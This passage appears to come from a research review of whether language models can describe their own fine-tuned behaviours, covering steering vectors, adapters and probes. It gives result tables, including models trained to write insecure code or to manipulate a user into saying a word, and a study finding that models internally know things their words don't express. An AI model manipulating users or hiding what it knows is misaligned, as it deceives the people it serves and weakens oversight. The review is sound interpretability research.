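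This is closer to a stated rule than a list of preference weights is, and the vector acts much like a task vector. But the researchers found this vector by training, and one that forms while a model reads demonstrations may lack the features that make this one easy to describe. It could also have separable parts, as GPT-J's antonym vector seemed to. The researchers scored only whether the model's top-ranked token was correct, which is an easier test than writing out the rule.

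Some results also don't fit well with the idea of one existing concept. Training several times on the same function produced quite different vectors. None was especially similar to the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for the function's real name and for its meaningless one.

Layer 2 worked best for 3x + 2 and late layers worked poorly, which agrees with Atkinson and colleagues' findings about location. Models with adapters on all layers almost never described functions correctly, while models with adapters on a single early layer did well. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger adapters overfitted the training data. In both studies, models trained with fewer constraints were worse at describing what they had learned.

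### Risky choices and a likely shortcut

In their simplest task, Wang and colleagues trained the model to prefer risky or safe options and then asked about its attitude to risk. The logit lens decoded the vector for safety into words such as "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for "reduce" in several languages. Such a vector could produce a correct report just by making the word "cautious" more likely. If so, the model might also describe a stranger as cautious.

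The same concern applies to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which extended the work to models trained to write insecure code and models trained to trick a user into saying a particular word. The table shows the share of replies in which a model correctly described its trained behaviour after each of three kinds of intervention.

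| Trained behaviour | Adapter on all layers | Smallest possible adapter, one layer | Directly trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

A single vector was enough to produce most of the correct reports. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and neither helped the model report the other behaviour. This is evidence against training switching on a general ability to self-report, and is what we would expect if each vector promotes its own concept.

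Many of the questions called for a one-word answer, such as whether the model writes "secure or insecure code". Neither study reports asking the steered model about someone else's code or attitude to risk, which would show whether the vector merely promotes a word. Promoting a word could much less easily explain a model's reports of random weights on five attributes, because no single word would lead it to report 100 for noise and −40 for room size.

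### Separate directions for knowing and saying

In the Qwen experiments, accurate reports coincided with shared weights. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) describes the opposite situation, in which a model's activations contain information that its words don't express. It tested seven models on 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 impossible versions that lacked a key fact or contradicted themselves. One impossible problem asked for the number of license plates with two *different* letters that "must be the same", and Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170.

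The researchers trained two linear probes on each model's activations as it wrote its solution. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model treated it as solvable. On the license-plate problem, the knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, while the verbalization probe correctly predicted that the model would try to solve it.

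In the table, a probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column is the cosine similarity between the directions the two probes use.

| Model | Knowledge probe | Verbalization probe | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that models represent knowing and saying separately. They found support for this when they told Gemma in the prompt that a problem was very likely unsolvable. On 55% of the impossible problems, only the verbalization probe changed its prediction, and on 8%, only the knowledge probe did.

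The "knowledge" label is the true answer, which a probe can sometimes predict from features of the problem that the model never uses to judge solvability. The verbalization probe's accuracy may partly reflect the model's own text, since its activations came from throughout the written solution, including places where the model had already called the problem impossible. Consistent with this, its accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning models wrote more, while the knowledge probe's stayed roughly level. Two probes trained on different labels would also be unlikely to yield identical directions, even if the model had only one representation.

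Steering gives some evidence that the directions affect a model's answers, but only in Qwen. Pushing Qwen3 4B's activations along them made it reject more of the impossible problems. Unrestricted steering also made it reject up to 60 to 80% of the solvable ones, compared with 1% normally. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe detected an unsolvable problem largely avoided these false rejections. In Gemma and Llama, the same method shifted the probes' readings but had no measurable effect on what the models wrote.

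The study also differs from an articulation gap because its verbalization label records whether the model tried to solve the problem, so it describes the model's behaviour as much as its words. When Llama answered 1,170, its behaviour and its words agreed, and neither reflected information that a probe could find. By contrast, GPT-3 in ArticulateRules and Qwen at step 1,000 used the relevant information in their behaviour but failed to report it.
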